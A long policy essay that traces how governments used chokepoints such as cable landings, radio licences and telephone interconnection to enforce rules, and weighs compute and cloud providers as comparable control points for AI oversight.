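# Control points in telegraph, telephone and broadcasting as models for enforcing AI oversight

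## What makes a point in a network usable for enforcing rules?

A control point, or chokepoint, is a place in a communication or computing system that most activity must pass through and where someone can watch or stop it. For more than a century, governments used control points to enforce rules on the telegraph, the telephone and broadcasting, because they could not supervise every person who sent a telegram or made a call. An undersea cable had to come ashore somewhere, a small telephone company needed a connection to the dominant one, and a radio station needed a frequency. Whoever controlled those few points could set terms for everyone who depended on them.

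Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same practical problem because it has far too many users for a regulator to supervise one by one. Governments and researchers have therefore looked at earlier points in the supply chain: the chips that do the computing, the companies that rent them out, the developers that build AI models and the app stores that distribute AI apps.

Enforcement of this kind is indirect. Clark (2012), in *Control point analysis*, pointed out that governments shape the internet through laws and spending that affect the companies and other bodies that run it. A government therefore has to work out who those bodies are, what they can control and how to influence them. Lawyers know the idea from other trades. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who were not mainly responsible for misconduct but might have prevented it,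 such as an accountant whose client commits fraud.

### Stacks and layers

A stack is the set of things a service depends on, from hardware up to the user, and a layer is one level of it. *The Layers Principle* (Solum and Chung, 2004) divides the internet into six layers, with cables and radio links at the bottom, several levels of software above them, and the words and pictures people exchange at the top. A message travels down through the layers on the sender's side, across the cable, and up again on the receiver's, so a rule that cuts off a lower layer also cuts off everything that rests on it.

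AI is commonly divided more simply, into four layers. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, and Narechania, in *The AI Technology Stack*, both start with chips. The second layer is cloud infrastructure, the data centres whose computing power companies rent out. The third is the trained models, and the fourth is the applications, such as ChatGPT, through which most people use them. The older industries roughly fit a similar division.

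| Layer | Telegraph | Telephone | Broadcasting | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Wire, cable, telegraph instruments | Handsets, switchboards | Transmitters, receivers | Chips |
| Shared infrastructure | Landlines, undersea cables and their landings | Local and long-distance networks | Radio frequencies | Cloud data centres |
| Service | Telegraph companies | Telephone companies | Stations and programme networks | Models and their developers |
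| What the user gets | A telegram | A call | A programme | An application, such as a chatbot |

The last column differs from the others. A data centre does the computation itself, whereas a cable carries messages that somebody else wrote. A trained model is also a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who obtains it can copy, which was not possible with a cable landing.

One company can also occupy several layers. Until its break-up in 1984, AT&T's Bell System made telephones and ran most of the US telephone network. Google rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications. A rule aimed at one layer then applies to a company that can shift business between layers or favour its own products in the layer above. Sitaraman worries that cloud companies could favour their own products in this way.

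### Licences, frequencies, connections and equipment

A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. It usually has conditions and an expiry date, so the holder has to apply again, and the regulator can review the holder's conduct before deciding. It also shifts the burden of proof, because the applicant must show that it qualifies, whereas under an ordinary prohibition the government must find an offender and prove the harm. Operating without permission is itself an offence. In 1920, for example, the US Navy stopped Western Union from landing a cable at Miami without a permit.

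Governments can control spectrum, the range of radio frequencies, because two strong transmitters on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. Broadcasters themselves therefore want someone to keep them apart. Governments first allocate bands to kinds of use, such as television or shipping, and then assign specific frequencies to individual stations. The regulator thus rations something that every station needs and cannot make for itself.

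Interconnection links two networks so that users of one can reach users of the other. A telephone company with few subscribers has little to sell without such a link, so it will accept many conditions to get one. Regulators may also order the dominant company to connect rivals on fair terms, much as they require a common carrier to accept all customers and messages. Sitaraman proposes similar rules for AI, including equal access to essential infrastructure and separate ownership of different layers.

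Equipment approval applies to manufacturers. They submit each design for testing, and nobody may legally sell the device or connect it to the network until the design passes. The regulator then deals with dozens of factories and importers instead of inspecting millions of homes.

### Six tests of a control point

All these instruments need a suitable place to act. Six tests help to tell whether a place will do.

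1. Most activity passes it. The internet once looked immune to control because data can take many routes. Yet about 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of the traffic between continents, according to figures cited by Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them near the Egyptian coast, and large parts of South Asia and the Middle East lost their internet connections.

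2. Few hands hold it. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, traced business links among thousands of AI organisations in more than 13,000 public documents. They used an index of concentration on which 1 means a monopoly and a figure near 0 means many equal players. It came to 0.054 for chips and computing power, 0.036 for models and 0.026 for data. These numbers count reported relationships, and the authors expect that an index based on revenue would be higher.

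3. Violations are visible there. Anyone with a receiver can hear a radio station that has strayed from its frequency. A large data centre is hard to hide too, but a view of the building does not tell an inspector what the computers inside are doing.

4. Someone can refuse service there. A cloud company can close an account. The publisher of a scientific paper cannot call back the copies that readers have already downloaded.

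5. The regulator has lawful authority. Zittrain (2003), in *Internet Points of Control*, followed data through five phases, from the source and its internet provider, across the networks in the middle, to the recipient's provider and finally the recipient. Whoever wants to block illegal material has to pick a party that is both legally answerable and able to stop it. The source is the natural target, but sources can be numerous, and even a reachable one has rights. The US Supreme Court struck down a law against sending indecent material to minors because it would also have kept lawful material from adults. Pennsylvania tried the other end, with a law under which its attorney general could obtain court orders making internet providers block sites with illegal pornography.

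6. The harm in question arises there. Solum and Chung advise lawmakers to keep the distance between the layer they regulate and the layer they want to affect as short as possible. Their example is a country that cuts its main cable links to keep out pornography. It loses baseball scores and scholarly papers as well, and determined users still get through by satellite or an international telephone call. Radio interference is the opposite case, since it arises at the transmitter and a rule about transmitters hits it squarely.

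Most real control points pass some of these tests and only partly pass others. The test that few companies control the point also has a drawback, because a company that is easy for a regulator to find often has the money and the motive to influence that regulator.

### Watching and cutting off

Seeing a violation and refusing service are separate powers, and a government may have one without the other. Farrell and Newman base their account of state power on that difference. They observe that in many networks, most traffic comes to flow through a few hubs, because new members join where most others already are and costs fall with size. Companies built these hubs for efficiency or profit, but the hubs are also useful to any state with authority over them.

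The first use is to watch. Farrell and Newman call it the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers could see everyone. Before the First World War, Britain's place at the centre of trade, finance and insurance gave its planners an unusual view of where strategic goods were going. The second use is to deny access, which they call the chokepoint effect. (Elsewhere "chokepoint" usually means the place, whichever way a government uses it.)

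SWIFT, the messaging cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions, shows both. It had some 11,000 member institutions by 2016. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the United States used SWIFT data after the September 2001 attacks to target organisations funding terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States needed European agreement to use the hub fully.

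On the internet, by contrast, Farrell and Newman found that the United States could oblige the companies at the hubs to hand over information without its allies' help, but had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to shut other states out. To use a hub, a state therefore needs jurisdiction over it and laws and agencies suited to the particular use, as well as the right physical position in the network. Rules on privacy or free speech may also forbid uses that are technically possible.

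### When bypass becomes cheap

Bypass means getting the same result by a route that avoids the control point. A simple model illustrates how bypass makes a rule ineffective. Its figures are not estimates from any industry.

Suppose a firm has three choices. It can comply, at cost *c*. It can bypass the control point, at cost *b*. Or it can stay and break the rule, in which case it faces a penalty *F* with probability *p*, for an expected penalty of *p* × *F*. A firm that looks only at cost takes the cheapest option, so the rule holds only while

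*c* < *b* and *c* < *p* × *F*.

Suppose complying with a rule costs a firm $10 million and bypassing the control point costs $40 million. If the chance of getting caught is one in two and the penalty is $60 million, the expected penalty is $30 million. The firm complies because bypass has an expected total cost of $70 million.

Now a new technology cuts the cost of bypass to $6 million. The firm leaves, even though the rule and the penalty are unchanged. Raising the penalty tenfold, to $600 million, would not bring it back, because a firm that bypasses the control point is no longer breaking the rule. The regulator can make compliance cost less than $6 million or get the law extended to the new route, which raises *b* again.

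Poor visibility causes a different failure. If bypass again costs $40 million but the chance of detection falls to one in ten, the expected penalty is $6 million, and the firm stays where it is and cheats. In this case, raising the penalty above $100 million does restore compliance, at least in theory.

The six tests help determine these quantities. If nearly all activity has to pass a point, *b* is high. If violations are visible there, *p* is high. The power to refuse service can make *F* very large, since exclusion may put a firm out of business. The model leaves out, among other things, firms that obey the law on principle and firms that misjudge their chances. It also treats *b* as the same for everyone, although a large company can spread the cost of building its own route over far more traffic than a small one can.

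Bypass can also become more attractive without any fall in *b*, because staying has become worse. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) describes how this happened with Brazil's undersea cables. Most of Brazil's traffic to Europe ran through landing points in the United States, since the one direct cable was small. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting data at such landings. Brazil, with money from the European Union, then sped up work on EllaLink, a direct cable to Europe it had first planned in 2012. Each of EllaLink's four fibre pairs has about 78 times the capacity of the old direct cable. A century earlier, Germany had similarly responded to Britain's control of undersea cables by developing wireless.

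### Computing power as a candidate

The most developed case for a control point in AI concerns compute, the computing power used to train and run models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases this case on four properties.

Compute is detectable because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a researcher's talent. Its supply is also concentrated, since one company makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips.

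Sastry and colleagues compared compute with the other inputs to AI and rated it high on all four counts. They rated data and algorithms low on detectability, and trained models low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They also note that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts. Learning that would require monitoring by its owner, which would reduce privacy.

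Detectability, excludability and concentration closely match three of the six tests, and quantifiability helps a regulator define where a violation begins. The four properties don't establish whether a regulator has lawful authority or whether the harm arises at the chip.

On the last question, Sastry and colleagues depart from the advice of Solum and Chung. A chip does no harm by itself, and most of the harm people fear from AI comes when someone uses a finished model. Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators should act on use, but argue that acting only at that stage would be too late for the gravest risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so its users are hard to find, and someone may have stolen the weights. They compare control of compute with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

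The comparison is fair for dangers that only very large training runs can create, because the capability arises in the data centre before anyone has a copy to misuse. It is much weaker for a small specialised model or one whose weights are already on the internet, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls on compute would be less effective in both cases.

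## How did governments control the telegraph, undersea cables and early radio?

Most European governments controlled the telegraph in the simplest way, by owning it. Britain joined them in 1870, when its Post Office took over the country's private telegraph companies. The United States left the telegraph, and later the telephone, in private hands, so its officials needed another way to control the companies.

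In 1910 Congress passed the Mann-Elkins Act, which made telegraph, telephone, cable and wireless companies common carriers. It put their interstate and foreign business under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which until then had dealt mostly with railways. Rates had to be just and reasonable, and customers could complain to the commission if they were not. The commission was busy with railways, however, and decided only a handful of telephone and telegraph cases before Congress gave the job to a new agency in 1934. The Act also did not require companies to get the commission's permission to open a line or bring a foreign cable ashore, and that gap caused a good deal of trouble ten years later.

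### Marconi's refusal to exchange messages

In the early 1900s the companies of the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi dominated wireless telegraphy at sea. They usually leased equipment to shipowners and supplied an operator, who exchanged messages only with other Marconi stations except in emergencies. This was partly because British law gave the Post Office a monopoly on carrying telegrams for payment. A company that passed messages only among its own stations could argue that it was not infringing that monopoly.

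The policy was also very good for Marconi's business. Shipowners choosing a wireless set cared mainly about which stations their ships could reach, and Marconi had the most stations on shore, so a rival with a better set could still struggle to sell it. In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from New York on a liner with German equipment and found that Marconi stations would not exchange messages with it. Marconi's side replied that it had paid for the shore stations, that competitors wanted to use them for free, and that some of those competitors were infringing its patents. The first two points were fair, but a charge for each message would have addressed them.

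Germany called international conferences in Berlin in 1903 and 1906. The second produced a radiotelegraph convention, in effect from 1908, that required coast stations open to the public and ships at sea to exchange messages regardless of the make of equipment the other used. Each government that joined promised to impose this rule on private stations under its authority. Britain could do this because, since 1904, running a wireless station there had required a Post Office licence.

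This interconnection rule was an early example of governments taking a control point away from the company that had created it. It left a large gap, however, because the duty covered only messages between ship and shore. A separate agreement extended it to messages between ships, but Britain and Italy, the two countries closest to Marconi, did not sign it. A new convention closed the gap in 1912, a few months after the *Titanic* sank.

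### Wartime seizure of stations and wires

War gave governments much stronger powers. The day after Britain declared war on Germany in 1914, it cut five German undersea cables (McGeehan and Wahl, *To Rule the (Air)Waves*). Germany then had to send more of its traffic by wireless, which Britain and Germany's other enemies could intercept.

The United States began to take over radio stations while it was still neutral. The Navy took over the station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, in 1914 and the one at Sayville, New York, in 1915, according to the chronology in *The Continuous Wave*, a history of early American radio (Aitken, 1985). German companies had built both. When the country entered the war in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the Navy to take every radio station it needed and allowed the government to close the rest. A second order that month required officials to remove the equipment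 from stations the Navy did not want. Wilson could do this because the Radio Act of 1912 let the president close or take over stations in wartime.

The Navy had to find the stations before it could close them. A trade journal had estimated in 1915 that there were more than 100,000 private stations and that dismantling them would be a tremendous task. According to McGeehan and Wahl, the Navy's listening posts each watched a band of frequencies, several posts took bearings on a suspicious signal, and investigators drove to the place where the bearings crossed. The Navy could locate a transmitter this way whenever its owner used it, but not a receiver, so investigators also had to look for aerials disguised as clotheslines.

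Another order of April 1917 gave the Navy censorship of undersea cables and the Army censorship of telegraph and telephone lines. In 1918 the government took over the wire companies, and the Post Office ran them for about a year.

Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted the Navy to keep control of radio after the war. He told Congress that stations interfered with one another and that only a single owner, the Navy, could prevent it. The companies lobbied against the plan and won. Congress ordered the telephone, telegraph and cable systems returned to their owners in July 1919, and the radio stations went back to theirs on 1 March 1920. Between those dates, the Navy still ran the country's most powerful radio stations, which belonged to a British-controlled company.

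### The Alexanderson alternator

Early transmitters made radio waves with electric sparks. Aitken compares each spark to striking a bell, because it set off a wave that quickly died away. The signal also spilled over many frequencies. Ernst Alexanderson, an engineer at General Electric (GE), developed a large spinning generator, or alternator, that produced a steady wave on one frequency. By 1918 GE had installed a 200-kilowatt alternator at New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a station belonging to American Marconi, the US branch of Marconi's British company. In 1919 the alternator was the best machine for sending messages across an ocean, and only GE made it.

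The British company wanted exclusive use of it. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), Marconi offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters, or $127,000 each. GE preferred to supply them for a royalty. Marconi then offered another $1 million towards development, on which GE had spent more than $1 million.

Britain already dominated the world's undersea cables, and U.S. Navy officers feared the alternator would let it dominate long-distance radio as well. No statute let them forbid the sale. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Acting Secretary of the Navy, wrote to GE on 4 April 1919 asking it to confer with the department before reaching a final agreement. On 7 and 8 April, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met GE's executives in New York. The executives pointed out that no American company could buy the machines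 and that they owed it to their shareholders to recover the money. Bullard and Hooper appealed to their patriotism, and the directors voted to break off the talks with Marconi.

Bullard also told Owen Young, who led the negotiations for GE, that President Wilson took a personal interest in the matter. The evidence for this is thin. Howeth, a retired Navy captain who strongly sympathized with the officers, found no record of any instructions to Bullard and noted that accounts of the conversation differ. Nobody looked into it until 1929, after Wilson and Bullard had both died. GE's directors may have given up their best customer because of an undocumented presidential wish.

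GE now had an expensive machine and no buyer. The Navy officers suggested that GE start its own international radio company, and helped draft a charter under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly. Daniels would not sign it without consulting the cabinet and Congress, because it appeared to create a monopoly. GE decided to go ahead without the Navy's formal support.

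The new company needed stations, and the obvious way to get them was to buy American Marconi. Hooper had bluntly told its general manager that foreign control of American international communications had to end. The British directors were reluctant, but their belief that Congress might pass a law against foreign control of wireless stations persuaded them to sell GE 364,826 shares on 5 September 1919.

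GE incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919. Its articles allowed only US citizens to be directors or officers. Foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 percent of the stock, on certificates marked as foreign shares. Another article let the directors give the government a part in running the company, and the Navy sent Bullard to board meetings at their invitation. The Navy officers had wanted a strong American company. RCA took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff, which together with the alternator gave it what Howeth calls a virtual US monopoly of long-distance radio between fixed points.

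Enforcement took very little effort because there was one manufacturer and one large customer, and the Navy needed only one decision from one board. There was also no hearing, no published explanation and no ruling that anyone could appeal.

The alternator did not stay important for long. RCA opened Radio Central, its big new station on Long Island, with alternators in 1921, but engineers were already building powerful transmitters from vacuum tubes. That December, amateurs sent short-wave signals across the Atlantic using a tiny fraction of an alternator's power. Britain's Marconi company, which had been unable to buy the alternator, opened a commercial short-wave service between Britain and Canada in 1926, so it had cheaper and better technology within about seven years of the Navy's appeal. The limit on foreign ownership lasted much longer. Congress put the same 20 percent ceiling into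 the Radio Act of 1927, and a version of it still applies to American broadcasters.

### The Miami cable, 1920 to 1921

The next dispute began with a British monopoly in Brazil, where the Western Telegraph Company had the exclusive right to connect coastal cities by cable until 1933. Western Union, the largest American telegraph company, had tried to get its own Brazilian concession. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Brazil (Morgan)*, Western Union found the terms unacceptable and suspected the British company's influence. It then agreed to work with that company. The British would lay a cable from Brazil to Barbados, and Western Union would connect it to Miami Beach with a second cable.

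The State Department objected that the connection would help preserve the British monopoly. It was also supporting All America Cables, an American rival of both firms that had just won the right in Brazil to build its own lines. The Morning Oregonian's *Cable War Kept Up* (1920) reported the two sides' arguments before a Senate committee in December 1920. Newcomb Carlton, Western Union's president, charged that the government was protecting All America, which had monopolies of its own in Colombia, Nicaragua and Salvador. Elihu Root Jr., for All America, replied that Western Union's contract required it to give the British company all the business it collected in the United States.

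Western Union and the government also disagreed about the permission. Carlton said that Western Union had told the State Department its plans could not change once the cable was on board ship, and had heard nothing for four months. Norman Davis, the Acting Secretary of State, said that Wilson had postponed the decision until after an international conference on communications, that the company had been warned of this, and that the Navy received its orders when the company seemed likely to go ahead anyway. Both accounts could be true. The authorities had told Western Union that it needed the president's permission, and the company sent the ship without it.

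*Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*, by the Cornish telegraph museum PK Porthcurno, uses the ship's records to trace the voyage of the British cable ship *Colonia*. The ship left London on 15 July 1920 with 7,322 tons of cable. On 31 July, at Hampton Roads in Virginia, a Western Union representative told the captain that the licence had not arrived, but the ship left for Miami two days later. On 3 August the British Embassy ordered it by wireless to suspend the work, and the US Navy sent four destroyers to prevent a landing. On 6 August a Navy ship brought out two American admirals and the British vice-consul, who told the captain to anchor outside American waters. The captain also learned that the Navy had authority to use force.

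Admiral Edwin Anderson pointed out that the Navy could do nothing about a cable beyond American territorial waters, which ended three miles from the beach. The *Colonia* therefore fixed the end of the cable to a buoy just outside that limit and laid the rest to Barbados. Western Union could not use the cable, although nearly all of its 1,638 nautical miles (according to the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications) were now in place.

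The Navy also refused to let Western Union lay a short cable between Miami Beach and the city of Miami. The company made the request later in August, saying it needed the cable for its Key West line whatever happened about Barbados. It already had the usual kind of permit from the War Department. George Grafton Wilson's *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States* (1922) reprints Anderson's letters of refusal.

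Western Union then proposed to bypass the restriction by splicing the idle Barbados cable to one of the three cables it already had between Key West and Cuba. The US president revoked the permit for one of the three and sent a new permit covering them all, which the company refused to accept. In December 1920 the American minister in Havana reported that Cuba's president would probably suspend Western Union's concession at once if Washington asked (Long, 1920, *The Minister in Cuba (Long) to the Acting Secretary of State*). His informant was All America's lawyer. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published diplomatic papers for 1921 that include a group on the suspension of Western Union's Cuban landing permit.

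However, the government lost in court. A federal judge in New York refused its request for an injunction against both the Miami landing and the Cuban route. In *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with him and ordered him to dismiss the case. The appeal judges held that the power to permit or forbid a landing belonged to Congress. Congress had permitted some cables, the president had permitted others, and companies had laid some with no permit at all, so the president could not claim the power from settled practice. The judges were also inclined to think that an older law on telegraph lines already gave Western Union the right to land its cable.

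George Grafton Wilson, writing in an international law journal, took the opposite view of the history. He wrote that presidential control had been established policy since 1869, though he admitted that some official rulings did not fit this policy. His admission gives some support to the judges, who had asked whether the practice was consistent enough to create a power.

The Navy stayed after the ruling. On 5 March 1921, the day after Warren Harding succeeded Wilson as president, Western Union's ship *Robert C. Clowry* picked up the buoyed end of the cable about four miles from shore. According to a newspaper report, *U.S. Sub Chaser Fires Shot at Cable Ship*, a naval patrol vessel fired across its bow, brought it into port and held the crew under arrest for a few hours. Carlton said the ship was only testing the cable. Nobody had withdrawn the previous summer's orders, and the Navy was enforcing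 them in waters where its own admiral had said it could not stop a cable.

### The 1921 Act and the bargain over South America

The government appealed to the Supreme Court and asked Congress for the missing power. Charles Evans Hughes, the new Secretary of State, told a House committee that Western Union's lawsuit had created an emergency of unusual importance, according to the New Zealand newspaper report *Foreign Cables*. Congress acted first, passing the *Act of May 27, 1921*, now known as the Cable Landing License Act. Under the Act, nobody may land or operate a cable between the United States and a foreign country without a written licence from the president.

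The president may refuse or revoke a licence, after notice and a hearing, to help secure landing rights in other countries, protect American rights and interests abroad, or promote national security. The applicant need not have done anything wrong. The president may also attach conditions to keep rates and service reasonable, but may not give anyone an exclusive right to land. Landing a cable without a licence can bring a fine of up to $5,000 or a year in prison. The fine would have been small for a company like Western Union, but a court can also impose the more serious penalty of ordering the company to remove the cable.

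Hughes acted on the first purpose immediately. He left Western Union's finished cable idle and earning nothing while he negotiated over the monopolies at the other end. By early 1922 Western Telegraph had offered to give up its exclusive rights in South America. The offer would take effect only when the governments concerned had accepted both it and a matching waiver from All America Cables, which held similar rights on the west coast.

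Britain thought that this was enough. On 3 July 1922 the American ambassador in London passed on the Foreign Office's question about which condition the British company had still not met, in the telegram *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State*. Hughes answered on 17 July, in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*, that the Miami licence was on hold pending word from Argentina. On 11 August the ambassador in Buenos Aires, Riddle (1922), reported in *The Ambassador in Argentina (Riddle) to the Secretary of State* that Argentina no longer saw the British contract as an obstacle to giving an American company equal privileges, which was the answer Hughes wanted. The *Clowry* eventually laid the last stretch of cable to the beach.

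PK Porthcurno credits the courts with ending the dispute in late June 1922. That is hard to accept, because the telegrams show that Hughes was still withholding the licence three weeks later under an Act that had superseded the judgment. Western Union waited more than a year for a licence after winning its case.

Other governments also controlled cable landing sites. While Hughes was holding up the Miami cable, American companies wanted to land cables in the Azores, the Portuguese islands in the mid-Atlantic, and Britain was opposing them in Lisbon. A Foreign Office official told Harvey that the British firm objecting to the American plans was the same one being harmed by the delay at Miami, and that the British government had taken note of this. He added that a Miami licence might not end the opposition. Hughes insisted that the two matters were unrelated, but British officials probably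 didn't find this convincing.

### How the Act works now

The Act is still in force, but in 1954 President Eisenhower handed responsibility for licence applications to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications. The FCC needs the State Department's approval to grant or revoke a licence, which normally lasts 25 years. A committee of security and law-enforcement agencies, known as Team Telecom, examines applications with foreign connections and advises the FCC to grant them, refuse them or attach conditions.

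Security has become the main ground for refusal. Google and Facebook, for instance, backed a cable from Los Angeles to Hong Kong. Much like Western Union, they gambled that a government would not let a cable already on the seabed go to waste. They had laid most of it by June 2020, when Team Telecom advised against the Hong Kong connection, saying it could expose Americans' data to the Chinese government. The companies gave up that branch and later received a licence to use the parts that ran to Taiwan and the Philippines.

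In 2022 Team Telecom also advised the FCC to refuse a new cable link to Cuba, because the Cuban state telephone company would have controlled the landing station there. The FCC tightened its rules in August 2025. It now presumes that it should refuse applicants controlled by a foreign adversary, a category that includes China, and it bars new cables from using equipment made by companies on its security list, such as Huawei.

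## How did connection to the telephone network become a means of regulation?

After Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business. The Bell System refused to connect its lines to theirs, much as Marconi refused to exchange messages with rival stations. Regulators needed most of a century to take the decision about who could connect away from the Bell System. They now use connection to enforce their own rules, most visibly against carriers that let illegal calls onto the network.

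### Why the largest network gains by refusing

A telephone is worth more when it reaches more people. *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* (Nuechterlein and Shelanski, 2025) gives the example of a Midwestern city in 1900 with two unconnected telephone companies, one with 80 percent of the lines and the other with 20. At similar prices, most new customers would choose the bigger company because they could call four times as many people, and each new customer would make that company more attractive to the next. If the companies had to connect their networks, customers of either could call everyone, and the bigger company would lose this advantage.

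*Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997), a history of early competition between American telephone companies, shows that many customers gain from a single network even if it costs more to run. Suppose two unconnected companies each charge $5 a month. Anyone who wants to reach the whole town subscribes to both and pays $10. If a merged network charges $6, that customer saves $4, while a customer who was happy with one of the old networks pays $1 more.

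Companies also had a more respectable reason to refuse to connect with rivals, which Mueller explains with an example from the economist Gerald Brock. Each line costs $1 to supply, and customers A and B each pay $1 to talk to each other. A third customer, C, would pay only 80 cents to join, but A and B would each pay up to 40 cents extra to be able to call C. The company can therefore charge A and B $1.30 each and C 40 cents, which covers its costs and leaves everyone better off. If the company must connect with a rival, the rival can offer A and B lines for $1.10 each and still let them call C. The first company then keeps only C, at a loss, and has no reason to sign up more customers like C.

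### Bell's refusals and Vail's change of policy

In late 1894 the manager of an independent exchange in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, offered to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange so that his subscribers could call Lexington, about thirty miles away. Bell's head office told its local companies to refuse all such requests from what it called the opposition. An independent in Waukesha, Wisconsin, tried to get around this policy by subscribing to Bell's long-distance service like any other customer and wiring the line into its own switchboard. When Bell threatened to cut off the service, the independent obtained a court injunction.

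The law mostly favoured Bell. Telephone companies were common carriers and had to serve the public, but the Supreme Court had held in 1886, in a dispute between railways and parcel companies, that a carrier did not owe the same duty to other carriers. By 1897 the organised independents no longer wanted a connection, because they hoped to replace Bell with a national network of their own.

Bell's refusal to connect with independent companies did not protect its monopoly. The independents built their own lines, often in small towns that Bell had neglected, and Bell's market share fell from 95 percent in 1894 to 49 percent in 1907 (Pai 2013, *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*). Mueller argues that the refusals on both sides spread the telephone faster because each side had to build lines to match the other's reach. The independents could bypass Bell cheaply as long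 as so many towns had no telephones.

Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, offered connection on easier terms to independent companies in places that Bell did not serve. These places had more than half of the independents' telephones. Vail no longer required the companies there to use telephones from Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm. Bell usually still refused to connect companies that competed with it for the same customers. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell rose from about 300,000 at the start of 1907 to 1.2 million two years later. By 1914 Bell had connected nearly nine in ten of the independent telephones outside its own territory.

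This ruined the independents' plan for a national network, because the exchanges they had meant to link were joining Bell's. Bell also cut its long-distance rates in parts of Ohio, where its traffic rose by 53 percent and its revenue fell by only 12 percent. The state's main independent long-distance company lost so much business that its president began to sell it off.

Some states ordered competing telephone companies to connect their networks. In Portland, Oregon, a hotel had an independent company's telephones in its 400 rooms and Bell telephones only in the public areas, so guests had to walk to the lobby or a hallway to call a Bell subscriber. Bell proposed that the hotel install a second telephone in every room. The state commission instead ordered the companies to link their switchboards at the hotel and charge three and a half cents a call. Bell had reason to fear such orders, because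 after one in La Crosse, Wisconsin, its local subscribers gradually left until it closed the exchange. In Janesville, Wisconsin, however, the two companies' market shares held steady. State courts disagreed about whether a commission could make a company share its network.

### The Kingsbury Commitment of 1913

By 1913 AT&T faced antitrust suits and a campaign for government ownership of long-distance lines. On 19 December its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the Attorney General a letter with three promises.

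AT&T sold its controlling stake in Western Union, as it had promised. But Pai points out that Western Union had never competed successfully in long-distance telephone service and lacked a suitable network for it. The sale therefore gave Bell no new telephone rival.

Bell also promised to stop buying competing independents, which protected competition in 1,234 cities and towns. But the promise did not rule out swaps, and the Justice Department indicated that it would not object if Bell and an independent exchanged territories, leaving each with about as many telephones as before and no competitor in its own area. Several large cities lost their second telephone company within a few years. In 1921 Congress removed the remaining restriction by letting regulators approve mergers.

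The third promise was to open Bell's long-distance lines to independent exchanges, but it covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and 95 percent of calls were shorter than that. An independent had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge. Bell's lines had to carry the call the rest of the way, so the independents' long-distance companies got none of this business. Bell's own subscribers could not call the independent's subscribers at all. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms. When the head of Buffalo's independent company asked for a two-way arrangement in 1914, Kingsbury refused.

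Pai, who was an FCC commissioner when he gave his speech, calls the commitment a case of regulatory capture. In his view, AT&T understood the business far better than the government did and persuaded the government to accept a monopoly disguised as a concession. Mueller agrees that the terms favoured AT&T but puts more weight on public opinion. Federal and state governments had the antitrust powers to stop the mergers but rarely used them, because voters and city councils were tired of having two telephone systems and usually supported a single one.

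Mueller's account fits the evidence better than Pai's. Pai argues that the offer of a connection discouraged independents from building a rival long-distance network, but hardly any of them accepted it. Most of the discouragement came before 1913, from Vail's selective connections.

### Hush-A-Phone, Carterfone and the standard plug

Bell also controlled what customers could attach to their telephones. Its tariffs, the terms of service that carriers file with regulators, banned any device that the telephone company had not supplied. One was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the telephone and kept people nearby from overhearing. Customers had bought more than 125,000 of them since 1921.

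The Hush-a-phone Corporation complained to the FCC in 1948. Seven years later the FCC sided with AT&T because it found that the device made the speaker's voice quieter and less distinct to the person at the other end. The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956). The judges noted that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not object to. They held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". They also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

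AT&T then rewrote its tariff but still banned devices that linked the telephone network to another system. The ban covered the Carterfone, a handset cradle that let a telephone caller talk to someone on a two-way radio, for instance on a ranch or an oil field. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sued AT&T, and the court referred the technical questions to the FCC.

In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found the Carterfone harmless and struck down AT&T's entire ban on connecting outside devices to the telephone network. AT&T had argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for it. The FCC replied that telephone companies could still exclude harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards.

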